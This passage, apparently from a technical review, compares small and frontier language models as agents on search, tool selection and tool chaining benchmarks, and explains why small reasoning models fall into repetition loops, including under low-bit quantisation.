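A model should also recognize when it lacks an answer, whether the answer is missing from the passages or from what it learned in training. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, *Jais 3* reports how often models decline to answer rather than guess, out of the questions they don't answer correctly. In English, this rate is above 80% for every Jais model, even the smallest, which has 0.9 billion parameters. It is below 19% for most of the other open models and below 2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. So even a very small model can learn to decline when it lacks an answer, and frontier systems are not automatically better at this. But the Jais models also decline some questions they might have answered correctly, and their overall scores are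 lower than those of the best models of their size.

### Searching for something hard to find

Direct measurements of how well small models write search queries are also rare. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) measures this indirectly by separating the search from the reading. The original benchmark, BrowseComp, asks questions whose short answers are very hard to find on the web, usually because several obscure clues have to fit together. BrowseComp-Plus replaces the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, so every agent searches the same material.

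GPT-4.1, a large model without step-by-step reasoning, answered 93.5% of these questions correctly when it was given all the relevant documents, but only 14.6% when it had to find them with a simple keyword search. The open model Qwen3-32B came much closer to GPT-4.1 when the documents were supplied than when they were not. Deciding what to search for next is the hard part for models of this size, and there is little reason to think it would be easier for smaller ones.

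Agents with 7 billion parameters do very badly on this test. In *MetaRAG* (2026), versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained to search for answers to ordinary factual questions scored 2.7% to 3.5% with keyword search. *CAFE* (2026) reports 4.4% for the same model before such training and 7.7% after. *SearchArt* (2026) reports 70.1% for GPT-5, though GPT-5 may have had a better search engine.

Size matters much less on ordinary questions. In *MetaRAG*'s experiments with seven sets of such questions, two 3B agents averaged 41.7% and 42.9%, and a 14B agent averaged 46.5%. The agents ran fewer than two searches per question, so there were few chances for a search to go wrong.

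Agents do far better if their training resembles real research. In *LiteResearcher*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B Qwen3 model on a local copy of 32 million web pages, where it made 73 million tool calls. Software wrote questions from individual pages and then deleted those pages, so the agent had to find the answers elsewhere. Before each stage of training, the researchers had the model try every question eight times and kept only those it solved at least once but not every time, because it would have learned nothing from the rest.

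The table compares the result with other small agents and with two frontier systems from 2025. GAIA questions need several steps of searching and reading, and xBench-DeepSearch is similar. In Seal-0, the search results tend to conflict or mislead.

| Agent | GAIA | xBench-DeepSearch | Seal-0 | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.1-3B | 69.9 | 75.0 | 41.4 | – |
| AgentCPM-Explore-4B | 63.9 | 70.0 | 40.5 | 24.1 |
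| LiteResearcher-4B | 71.3 | 78.0 | 41.8 | 27.5 |
| MiroThinker-8B | 66.4 | 60.6 | 40.4 | 31.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 71.2 | 66.0 | 53.4 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 76.4 | 77.8 | 51.4 | 54.9 |

*Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) reports the scores for the first model. The best small agents are level with or ahead of Claude 4.5 Sonnet on GAIA and xBench-DeepSearch, and close to GPT-5. They are about 10 points behind both models on Seal-0, which suggests they are worse at judging unreliable sources.

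GPT-5 scores twice as high as LiteResearcher-4B on BrowseComp, and newer frontier systems score higher still. *SearchArt* lists 84.4 for GPT-5.5 and 85.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, roughly three times the score of the best 4B agent. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) presents its lead over Claude 4.5 Sonnet as evidence that small models can close the gap, but the comparison with GPT-5 is more informative.

The small agents also had help with reading. When LiteResearcher-4B opens a web page, it receives a summary written for its question instead of the full page. On BrowseComp, another model also shortened each earlier step to one sentence whenever the context reached 64,000 tokens. If a larger model writes these summaries, it does much of the reading, and the 4B model mainly decides where to look. Qu and colleagues describe their system as suitable for running on a device, but anyone doing so must also run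 the model that writes the summaries. A fair test would have the 4B model write them itself.

### Can searching replace knowing?

Supporters of small models often argue that an agent needs to store few facts because it can look them up. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge* makes this argument for LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking. On AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test scored from −100 to 100 that penalises wrong answers, the model scores −83, compared with −66 for Qwen3-8B and −23 for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. Liquid AI advises against using its model for tasks that depend on knowledge but recommends it for agents, data extraction and answering questions from retrieved documents.

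The argument is reasonable for a single lookup. An agent that needs tomorrow's forecast has to call a tool no matter how much it knows, and an agent that searches a company's own files gains little from knowing history. The results on ordinary questions also support the argument, since 3B agents score within 5 points of a 14B agent.

Looking things up works less well when the agent can't tell what to search for. Suppose a question describes a scientist through three obscure clues. A model that was trained on text about this person may guess the name, search for it and confirm the clues one by one, while a model that wasn't must start from the clues, each of which fits many people. Searching from the clues takes more steps, and each step adds text to the context and another chance of error.

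Some of the success of strong search agents seems to come from such guesses. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines whether agents really search or only verify what they already know. In a pilot study by its developers, agents relied on their own knowledge in existing benchmarks, whose questions don't change, so the developers built a new benchmark designed to prevent this. If they are right, part of the gap on BrowseComp is a gap in knowledge, and the overall gap should shrink on questions about recent events that no model has read about. Comparing small and frontier agents on such questions would be useful.

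A search tool also can't help if a model that knows little answers confidently instead of calling it. The score of −83 indicates that LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking often answers wrongly when it could decline. The Jais models show that training can correct this, but only when they reason at length first. They rarely decline to answer with a short reasoning budget, so a developer who cuts the reasoning to make a phone agent faster may also remove the step in which the agent detects that it needs to search.

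## How well do small models choose tools and chain them?

The best small models score almost as well as frontier systems on the standard function-calling benchmark, and they can pick the right tool out of hundreds if the harness first cuts the list to about ten. Chaining calls is harder. Small models come close to much larger ones in simulated telephone support but are far behind in a command-line terminal and in difficult web research.

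### Valid calls and finished tasks

Using tools takes three skills: writing a valid call, choosing the right tool, and using the result of one call in the next, which is what the order trap in PolAgentBench tests. The gap between single calls and longer tasks that Haque and colleagues found on BFCL differs widely from model to model:

| Model | Single calls | Multi-turn tasks |
|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-3B | 88.2% | 55.6% |
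| Qwen3-4B | 82.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 80.0% | 16.9% |
| xLAM-2-1B | 72.4% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 67.8% | 1.4% |

Qwen3-1.7B is less than 3 points behind Qwen3-4B on single calls but finishes only half as many of the longer tasks. Salesforce trained its xLAM-2 models for function calling, which seems to have helped the 3B model a lot and the 1B model hardly at all.

In October, NVIDIA (2026) published a similar comparison of four newer models, each with roughly 4 billion parameters. ToolSandbox, in the last column, tests tool use when earlier calls change the situation for later ones.

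| Model | BFCL, version 3 | τ²-bench | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 70.9 | 75.1 | 69.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B | 68.5 | 55.1 | 68.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 66.4 | 38.5 | 65.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 61.1 | 29.2 | 57.9 |

The models are within 10 points of each other on BFCL but as much as 46 points apart on τ²-bench. Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, which NVIDIA pruned and distilled from a 9B parent, completes only 29% of τ²-bench's customer conversations. Training can explain some of the spread, but size can't explain it. NVIDIA built Bolt by training Gemma 4 E4B further, which added 2 points on BFCL and almost 17 on τ²-bench.

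Small models can now score close to frontier systems on BFCL. On version 4, Qwen lists 66.1 for Qwen3.5-9B, while *Salesforce Koa* (2026) reports 67.6 for GPT-5.5 and 54.0 for the older GPT-4.1. Different teams ran these tests, so the 1.5-point gap between Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5.5 means little. The total score also averages several kinds of task, so two models with the same total may have quite different weaknesses.

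### Ten tools instead of 443

Most benchmarks give the model only a few tools, but a company's agent may have hundreds, and many harnesses paste every tool's description into the context.

Caldeira (2026), in *Improve SLM tool calling without post-training*, tested what this does to small models. The catalogue contained all 443 functions from one part of BFCL, and each model answered the same 200 requests twice. In one run it saw the whole catalogue, about 60,000 tokens of text. In the other, a search engine first picked about ten likely tools, which took 1,400 tokens. The table shows how often the model named the right tool:

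| Model | Ten tools | All 443 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.0% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.5% | 2.5% |

With the short list of tools, the 8B model did as well as the 70B model. With the full catalogue, the small Llama models usually produced no valid call, while Qwen2.5 7B wrote valid calls to the wrong tools. Malformed calls may therefore be caused by a catalogue that is too long rather than by a model's inability to write JSON.

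The search was probably easier here than it would be in practice. BFCL requests tend to share words with the right function. For example, a request for the price of tomatoes at Whole Foods matches a function called `whole_foods.check_price`. Caldeira points out that company tools have names like `sync_records`, and that users don't phrase their requests in those words. The short list also did little to improve the arguments, which a model can still get wrong after choosing the right tool. All four models date from 2024, and newer small models, which handle long contexts better, may lose less accuracy when given the full catalogue.

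Many requests need more than one tool. In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, Zhou, Magesh and colleagues at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University (2026) trained Qwen3 models to handle these requests. They first had the models imitate examples by Llama-4-Maverick, a 402-billion-parameter model, and then used reinforcement learning. The model first splits a request into steps, such as "book a flight" and "find a hotel". A keyword search then returns up to 15 tools for each step, and the model chooses one.

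The reward for splitting a request depends on what the search finds:

precision = steps that find a needed tool / all steps

recall = (1 / N) × Σ (1 / rank of each needed tool found)

reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

N is the number of tools the request needs. Suppose it needs two and the model writes three steps. One step retrieves its tool at rank 1, another retrieves its tool at rank 4, and the last retrieves nothing useful. Precision is 2/3, recall is (1 + 1/4) / 2 = 0.625, and the reward is about 0.65. The model can raise the reward by dropping the useless step or by wording the steps more like the tool descriptions.

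The test counts a request as solved only if the model selects exactly the right set of tools. The table compares the trained models with the best of several ways of prompting Llama-4-Maverick:

| Test | Maverick, 402B | Trained 1.7B | Trained 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, tools used in training | 30.6% | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| ToolBench, mostly new tools | 20.8% | 23.7% | 25.8% |
| Gorilla, one tool per request | 16.0% | 21.2% | 29.9% |
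| CRAFT, one tool per request | 47.9% | 67.9% | 69.0% |
| TaskBench, several tools | 80.6% | 63.1% | 72.8% |

Before training, the 8B model solved 20.5% of the requests in the first row. After training, even the 1.7B model beats Maverick, which taught it, although Maverick came out in April 2025 and was no longer a frontier system by the time of this comparison. Maverick also helped decide which tools counted as needed, and the small models may have learned those conventions in training, while Maverick was only prompted and had to infer them. The small models' good results on Gorilla and CRAFT suggest that they learned more than these conventions. But Maverick does better on TaskBench, the only test with several tools per request and entirely new subjects.

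None of this tests chaining, because Zhou and colleagues assume that no step needs the result of another. That assumption rules out tasks such as looking up when a flight arrives and then booking a hotel for that night.

### The arithmetic of a chain

If every call succeeds with probability p, errors are independent and nothing repairs a failure, then a chain of t calls succeeds with probability pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the length H at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

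H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per call | Ten calls | Twenty calls | Calls until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 693 |

On a single-call test, a model with 95% reliability scores only 4 points below one with 99%. Over twenty calls, the gap grows to 46 points. This is one reason small models can look close to frontier systems on simple tests but much weaker in real use. It also means a small improvement in an already reliable model can make much longer tasks possible.

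However, the formula doesn't fully explain the results of Haque and colleagues. If independent errors caused the whole drop from single calls to multi-turn tasks, the same chain length should fit every model, because they all took the same test. But the observed drop implies a chain of about 5 calls for xLAM-2-3B and 11 for Qwen3-0.6B. The multi-turn tasks also require skills that single calls don't, such as keeping track of what has already changed, and the weakest models seem to lack them.

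### When a model reads its own mistakes

Errors in a chain aren't independent either. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to common five-letter words. In every turn, it receives one word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total.

When they answered without reasoning first, all the models with 8 to 32 billion parameters almost always got the first turn right, while the two 4B models did somewhat worse. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken about 69 turns for half of its runs to contain a mistake.

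To find out why, the researchers altered the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so old errors did not automatically cause new ones.

Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, presumably because the context was longer. This drop was smaller in larger models. But models also made more new errors when the history contained more errors, and larger size did not reduce this effect, which appeared even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Sinha and colleagues call it self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the way it began, so after many wrong sums it is likely to produce another.

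Self-conditioning, in which one error makes later errors more likely, makes no difference to the success rate when a single error fails the whole task. It matters for agents that can recover. Suppose an agent makes ten calls, each with a 5% chance of failing, and the harness stops the run after three failures. If errors are independent, the harness stops about 1% of runs. If the first failure raises the chance of each later one to 20%, it stops about 11%. In both cases, 60% of runs contain no errors, so the rate of error-free runs would not reveal the problem.

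Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained these models to solve the task rather than continue the text, or because the software deletes old reasoning, so the model reasons afresh on each turn. Removing earlier turns from the context also helped models that did not reason, but asking them to check their own answers was not enough. These results suggest letting a small agent reason and removing failed calls from its context once it has corrected them.

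Reasoning also greatly increases how much a model can do in one response. Without it, none of the models tested, including the 670-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, could reliably add more than six numbers at once. With it, three frontier models from 2025 did far better but varied widely. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

Calling tools differs from adding numbers because the agent may learn from an error message what went wrong. But Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in three agent benchmarks, including ALFWorld and WebShop. Bielik-Minitron-7B repeatedly misplaced the tool name in the Helsinki task, which looks similar, but a model that never learned the right format would do the same.

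### What narrow training buys

A very small model may be able to make up for its size by learning only one job. In a test reported in December 2025, OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter model that Meta released in 2022, was trained once through the fine-tuning data. It then reached a pass rate of 77.6% on ToolBench, compared with 26.0% for ChatGPT and 30.2% for ToolLLaMA, an earlier model for tool use.

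These rivals date from 2023, so the result isn't evidence about current frontier systems. ToolBench also covers only one family of tasks, and a model trained on its format has an advantage over a general chatbot that has to work it out from the prompt. The 77.6% can't be compared with the 41.5% scored by Zhou and colleagues' 8B model either, because that test required exactly the right set of tools. The OPT result shows that a tiny model can learn one fixed job well, much as the 45-million-parameter Needle 2 does with phone actions.

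A better test of narrow training includes tasks that the model has not practised. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of Qwen3-4B, using puzzles that a program can check, such as converting numbers between bases. One version of the model was trained on a 32B teacher's runs to solve problems by writing and running code. Another, called SMITH, was trained with reinforcement learning to write its own tools and then use them.

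| Version of Qwen3-4B | 13 practised puzzle types | 10 new types |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, reasoning in text | 58.0 | 55.7 |
| Untrained, with the CRAFT method | 74.1 | 76.5 |
| Distilled from a 32B teacher | 92.2 | 63.2 |
| SMITH | 85.2 | 79.9 |

The distilled model scores highest on familiar puzzles but loses 29 points on new ones, while SMITH loses only 5. The new puzzles aren't much harder, since the untrained model scores about the same on both sets. CRAFT, which prompts an untrained model to build and reuse tools, comes within 4 points of SMITH on the new puzzles. A developer whose tasks keep changing may therefore gain more from a better harness than from fine-tuning.

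### Where the gap is small and where it is large

In September 2026, MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, released K2 Horizon, a family of open models from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters (MBZUAI, 2026). Its 7B model is one of the strongest small agents so far. *K2 Horizon*, a model card from the university's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), gives results for Uno 8B, the 7B model with a small set of additional weights. The table compares some of these results with the best available scores for larger models on the same tests.

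| Test | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, version 4 | 66.1 (Qwen3.5-9B) | 67.6 (GPT-5.5) |
| τ²-bench, telephone tasks | 91.6 (Qwen3.5-9B) | 98.2 (Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 70.6 (K2-Horizon-7B) | 75.3 to 80.9 (six large models) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 39.1 (Uno 8B) | 54.5 (GPT-5.6-sol) |
| τ³-bench, banking | 25.8 (Uno 8B) | 48.0 (Qwen3.8-27B) |
| BrowseComp | 31.1 (MiroThinker-8B) | 85.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

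The telephone score comes from the 16-bit runs by Jang and colleagues. Uno 8B scores 90.1 on the same tasks, and the hosting company Doubleword lists 87 for Qwen3.5-9B. The maximum is 100, so no frontier system can beat Uno 8B by more than about 10 points. These tasks suit small models because the agent follows a written procedure and has only about a dozen tools. Uno 8B scores 67.1 on the shop tasks, so even customer service tasks aren't all easy for small models.

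SWE-bench Verified measures how well an agent fixes real bugs in open-source software. *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF* reports a score of 70.6 for the 7B model, compared with 50.8 for Qwen3.5-9B and 30.6 for Gemma 4-12B. The scores for the six large models in the right-hand column come from Alibaba Cloud's launch post for Qwen3.5 in early 2026. Frontier systems have improved since then, so the 7B model's real gap to the frontier is probably wider than the table suggests.

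On Terminal-Bench, where the agent works in a command line, the frontier system completes about 15 percentage points more of the tasks. That score is from Du and colleagues, who may have used a different harness, but the harness alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The banking test is hard for medium-sized models too. *K2 Horizon 32B FP8* lists scores of 22.5 for an unfinished 32B version of K2 Horizon, 23.5 for Muse Glimmer and 14.4 for IBM's Granite 4.2 30B. Uno 8B beats all three with about a quarter of the parameters, and only Qwen3.8-27B clearly beats it. Training evidently matters a great deal here too.

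Most of the K2 Horizon scores come from its developers, but an independent ranking broadly supports them. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, K2 Horizon 7B has a general capability score of 263, compared with 254 for Gemma 4 31B, 267 for Muse Glimmer and 303 for Qwen3.8-27B.

Small models also do badly on long plans. Qwen reports that Qwen3.5-9B scores 18.0 on DeepPlanning, a test of plans that must satisfy many conditions at once, and 29.8 on VITA-Bench, which simulates services such as food delivery and travel booking. An older Qwen model with 80 billion parameters scores 0.4 and 29.5, so small models are improving quickly even on these tests.

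There is less evidence about how well small models use MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Alibaba Cloud tested its large models on the MCP-Mark benchmark, but Qwen's model card gives no MCP results for the 4B and 9B versions. This is unfortunate because MCP makes it easy to connect an agent to hundreds of tools, and Caldeira's small models failed when they had that many.

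### Do most agent calls need a frontier system?

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from NVIDIA, argues that small models can handle much of an agent's work. An agent uses only a small part of what a large model can do, because its instructions and tools confine it to a few recurring jobs. A small model fine-tuned for those jobs should do them well enough, and fine-tuning can also make it keep to the output format the harness expects. Running a 7B model costs 10 to 30 times less than running a 70B to 175B model. The agent can still call a large model for individual steps that need broader ability.

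The paper also proposes a way to convert an existing agent to small models. The developer logs the agent's calls, removes private data and groups similar calls together. The developer fine-tunes a small model for each group, using 10,000 to 100,000 examples.

The paper argues that fine-tuning and longer reasoning can make a small model reliable enough, even if a large model of the same generation will always beat it. It also argues that agents break difficult problems into simple parts anyway. Zhou and colleagues' results support the first argument. The second is weaker because something has to break the problem into parts, and the small models did worse than the 402B model on TaskBench, where splitting an unfamiliar request was part of the task.

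Some of the paper's evidence is also poor. It cites the R1-distilled 7B model for outperforming Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but the same model did very badly at tool use and planning on ACBench, so a strong reasoning score evidently doesn't make a model a good agent.

Most of the disagreement arises because some people count calls and others count tasks. Suppose a small model can handle 93% of calls and the other 7% need a frontier system. If the hard calls are spread at random, 77% of twenty-call tasks contain at least one, and the small model can finish only the other 23% alone. In practice, hard calls probably cluster in hard tasks, so the small model could finish more tasks than this.

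This favours combining small and large models, as the position paper recommends. Sharma and Mehta also suggest using a small model by default and a large one for the hardest cases. NVIDIA reports a trial by the software company LangChain in which a router sent only 7% of calls to a frontier system. Over 145 multi-turn tasks, costs fell by 74% and accuracy by 6%. But the smaller model had 30 billion parameters, so a model below 10 billion would probably need help more often. Dividing the work among several small models is less promising. Wang (2026) found in *Rethinking Scale* that a single small agent with tools offered the best balance of performance and cost, while systems that passed requests between small agents added overhead for little gain.

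The savings also depend on how many tokens the model generates. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B generated about 260 million tokens on a set of general tests, compared with 57 million for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If each token costs 10 to 30 times less, generating 4.6 times as many makes the total cost only about 2 to 7 times lower. The position paper concedes that a busy data centre may also use its hardware more efficiently than a company running its own small model, and leaves the cost question open.

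## Why do small reasoning models repeat the same text?

Reasoning before each call can make a small agent more reliable, but small reasoning models sometimes repeat the same passage until they run out of tokens. An agent in such a text loop never reaches its next tool call. Loops are most common in small models, on hard problems, and when the software always picks the most likely token. Quantising a small model to 2 bits, and sometimes to 3, makes loops much more frequent.

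### Counting loops on AIME problems

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on two years of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. They count a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times. A looser rule of 10 tokens repeated 10 times would raise the rate for one 1.5B model from 30% to 84%, but nearly all the extra cases that the researchers read were harmless, such as a solution that reuses a long formula.

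The table shows how often two families of models looped when the software always took the most likely token:

| Family | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, with its teacher QwQ-32B in the last column | 30% | 10% | 4% |

The OpenThinker3 models learned from solutions that QwQ-32B wrote. A student model that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a main cause of looping.

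Harder problems usually cause more loops. The smaller OpenThinker3 model looped in 51% of its responses to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of those to the 20 easiest. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception. They often found and presented the answer, then endlessly repeated remarks such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." They got as far as presenting an answer more often on easy problems, so difficulty can't explain every loop.

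### Temperature and greedy decoding

Always taking the most likely token is called greedy decoding. The alternative is to draw the token at random, with a setting called temperature, T, that controls how much the likeliest tokens are favoured:

chance of drawing token i = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i. At T = 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens more strongly, and as T approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Developers often prefer low temperatures because the output is more stable and easier to reproduce, but every model Pipis and colleagues tested looped at low temperatures and looped less as the temperature rose.

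### When the right step is hard to learn

Suppose that at a certain point in its solutions, a teacher takes the next step of the argument 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. Restating is easy to learn because it only requires copying. The right next step depends on the problem. Let there be five equally common kinds of problem, each with its own right step, and suppose that the student can't tell them apart. It then has to use the same probabilities for all five: q₀ for restating and q₁ to q₅ for the five steps. Its average training loss is

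loss = −0.3 × ln q₀ − (0.7 / 5) × (ln q₁ + ln q₂ + ln q₃ + ln q₄ + ln q₅)

The loss is lowest when each probability equals the share of training examples with that action, which gives q₀ = 0.3 for restating and a probability of 0.7 / 5 = 0.14 for each of the five steps. The student has learned exactly how often to restate, but the probability of the right step has fallen from 0.7 to 0.14. Greedy decoding picks the most probable action, so the model restates. That leaves it in nearly the same position, so it restates again.

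Pipis and colleagues prove this for any number of steps n and any probability p of the easy action. The easy action keeps probability p, and each hard step gets (1 − p) / n. With p = 0.3, confusing three steps is enough to cause a loop, because each hard step gets 0.7 / 3, or about 0.23, which is less than the easy action's 0.3.

One experiment tested whether a real network behaves this way by training a model with 85 million parameters on walks through a small graph. A start node leads to a hub, and five paths lead from the hub to five ends, one of which is the goal. At every node, the training walks move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. Only the choice of path at the hub is hard. With greedy decoding, the trained model mostly moved back and forth between the start and the hub. It reached the goal in 5.5% of tests, although picking a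 path at random would reach it in 20%.

Shortening the paths made the right choice easier to learn, and the loops disappeared except in smaller networks. On a version of this easier task, a 12-layer network never looped, while a two-layer network went back from the hub to the start about 10 times per test and a single-layer network about 53 times. Limited capacity can therefore make a step hard to learn, which may be why small language models loop more.

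A similar thing happened on an AIME problem that sorts 12 letters into pairs. The 1.5B OpenThinker3 model kept restating that the letters in each pair are in alphabetical order. The researchers cut its text just before the final loop and sampled 50 continuations each from the student and the teacher at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained a useful insight into the problem, compared with one of the student's.

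### When the same mistake keeps coming back

Loops can also form when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the graph task, each training walk takes one of the five paths at random and returns to the start whenever it reaches a wrong end. A network that learned this perfectly would give each path a probability of 20%, but the trained network gave some paths closer to 15% and others closer to 25%.

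Such small errors do harm because they tend to persist from one visit to the hub to the next. If they changed at every visit, greedy decoding would try different paths. The most likely path stayed the same between consecutive visits 80% of the time. With greedy decoding, the network took its most-used path almost 12 times per test on average and reached the goal in only 44% of tests.

The network might be copying its own last choice, but the errors must persist for some other reason too. The second most likely path also stayed the same 60% of the time, and the network can't have been copying that path because greedy decoding never takes it.

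The 1.5B model did something similar on an AIME problem about numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, ran into a contradiction and started again, then made the same mistake several more times.

In the graph, a small change to the training data stopped the repetition. Pipis and colleagues made each path the walk had already tried 10 percentage points less likely to be chosen again. The network trained on these walks never repeated a path under greedy decoding and always reached the goal. Training language models on solutions that try something new after a failure might help in the same way, but the researchers did not test this.

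### Repetition makes itself more likely

Each repetition makes the next one more probable, whatever started the loop. In both AIME examples, the probability of the most likely token climbed towards 1 once the final loop had begun. This increase has a large effect on whether a long passage repeats in full. If every token in a 30-token passage has a probability of 90%, the model repeats the whole passage only 4% of the time, compared with 97% of the time at 99.9% per token.

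This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in chains of sums, where earlier errors made new ones more likely. In the graph task with the hard choice, the effect appeared even when only one training walk in 1,000 was an endless loop. The text that language models learn from probably contains some endless repetition too.

Even a strong model can get stuck in a loop that another model started. When QwQ-32B continued its student's text from a point where the student had already repeated the loop several times, it got stuck in the same loop in all five greedy attempts. When it continued from an earlier point in the same text, it found the mistake and solved the problem every time.

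*Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that models tend to start looping when their reasoning reaches an impasse, often after a reflective phrase, and that their attention becomes unusually concentrated just before the loop begins. Software might be able to use these signs to predict loops.

### What a higher temperature leaves unsolved

The earlier example, with 0.3 for restating and 0.14 for each of five steps, shows what temperature can and can't do. If we treat each action as a single draw, the chances are:

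| Temperature | Restate | Right step | One of the four wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 42% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 56% |
| Teacher, at 1 | 30% | 70% | 0% |

At higher temperatures the student model soon leaves the loop, but it still takes a wrong step four times as often as the right one. Changing the temperature doesn't alter that ratio, because the model never learned which step is right.

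The experiments support this. In a version of the graph task whose training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, the network at temperature 1 needed 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner, and reached the goal in 72% of tests. When small, persistent errors were the only fault, raising the temperature let the network reach the goal about 99% of the time in no more steps than its teacher. The OpenThinker3 students look more like the first case, since even at high temperatures they write much longer solutions than QwQ-32B.

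The graph task is far simpler than real reasoning. Each action is a single token, and the researchers know the correct probability of every one. In a real solution, a step can span many tokens and be worded in many ways, so nobody can list every possible step and compare their probabilities. Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that several causes probably act together in real models. Their experiments show that both mechanisms can produce loops, but not how many of the loops on AIME each one causes.

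### Does quantisation cause more loops?

Several controlled comparisons from 2026 suggest that quantizing models to 2 or 3 bits makes them loop more often. The table shows the share of responses that contain a loop. The studies define loops differently, so rates in different rows aren't directly comparable.

| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH-500 | 0% at 16 bits | 11 to 54% at 2 bits |
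| Qwen3-4B | AIME | 1% at 16 bits | 7 to 11% at 3 bits |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | not given | 90% at 2 bits |
| Qwen3-32B | MATH-500 | not given | 18% at 2 bits |
| Ornith-1.5-122B | LiveCodeBench | 0% at 4 bits | 0% at 2 bits |

The first two rows come from *Right On Q*, which counts only loops in wrong answers. The ranges cover three methods that train the quantised model on fixed texts. With on-policy distillation, which trains the quantised model on its own text to match its full-precision original, the rates were 2.4% for the 1.7B model and zero for the 4B model. After 100 steps of this training, the share of repeated tokens late in the 1.7B model's long responses had fallen from about 21% to about 1%.

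The Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B results are from *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* by Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026). They quantized the trained models with GPTQ and sampled at a temperature of 0.6. Greedy decoding raised the loop rate to 95% for the 8B model and 29% for the 32B model. Sampling at 0.6 was therefore not enough to stop the smaller model from looping, but it helped the larger one. Across all their models and tests, accuracy fell most where looping increased most.

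Loops can also cancel the speed gained from compression. In eight combinations of model and test where the reasoning became unstable but the model was still partly useful, the 2-bit versions generated each token faster than the 16-bit ones but took about four times as long overall.

The risk of endless loops seems much smaller at 4 bits. When Qwen3-8B was compressed to a 4-bit format called NVFP4, its average accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.9%, but it finished its reasoning in nearly every run, which it couldn't have done if it were stuck in a loop. This evidence is indirect, and direct counts of text loops in 4-bit models of this size are hard to find.

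The last row of the table, from *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (Jha, 2026), is for a 122-billion-parameter model. Each layer has 256 small subnetworks, called experts, and uses eight of them for each token. Rounding the model's weights to 2 bits caused no loops, but also removing three quarters of its experts made it loop on 44 of 120 programming problems. The remaining experts were identical to those in the unpruned 2-bit model, so the pruning must have caused the loops. Looping seems to depend on how badly compression damages the model's choices, not on the number of bits itself.

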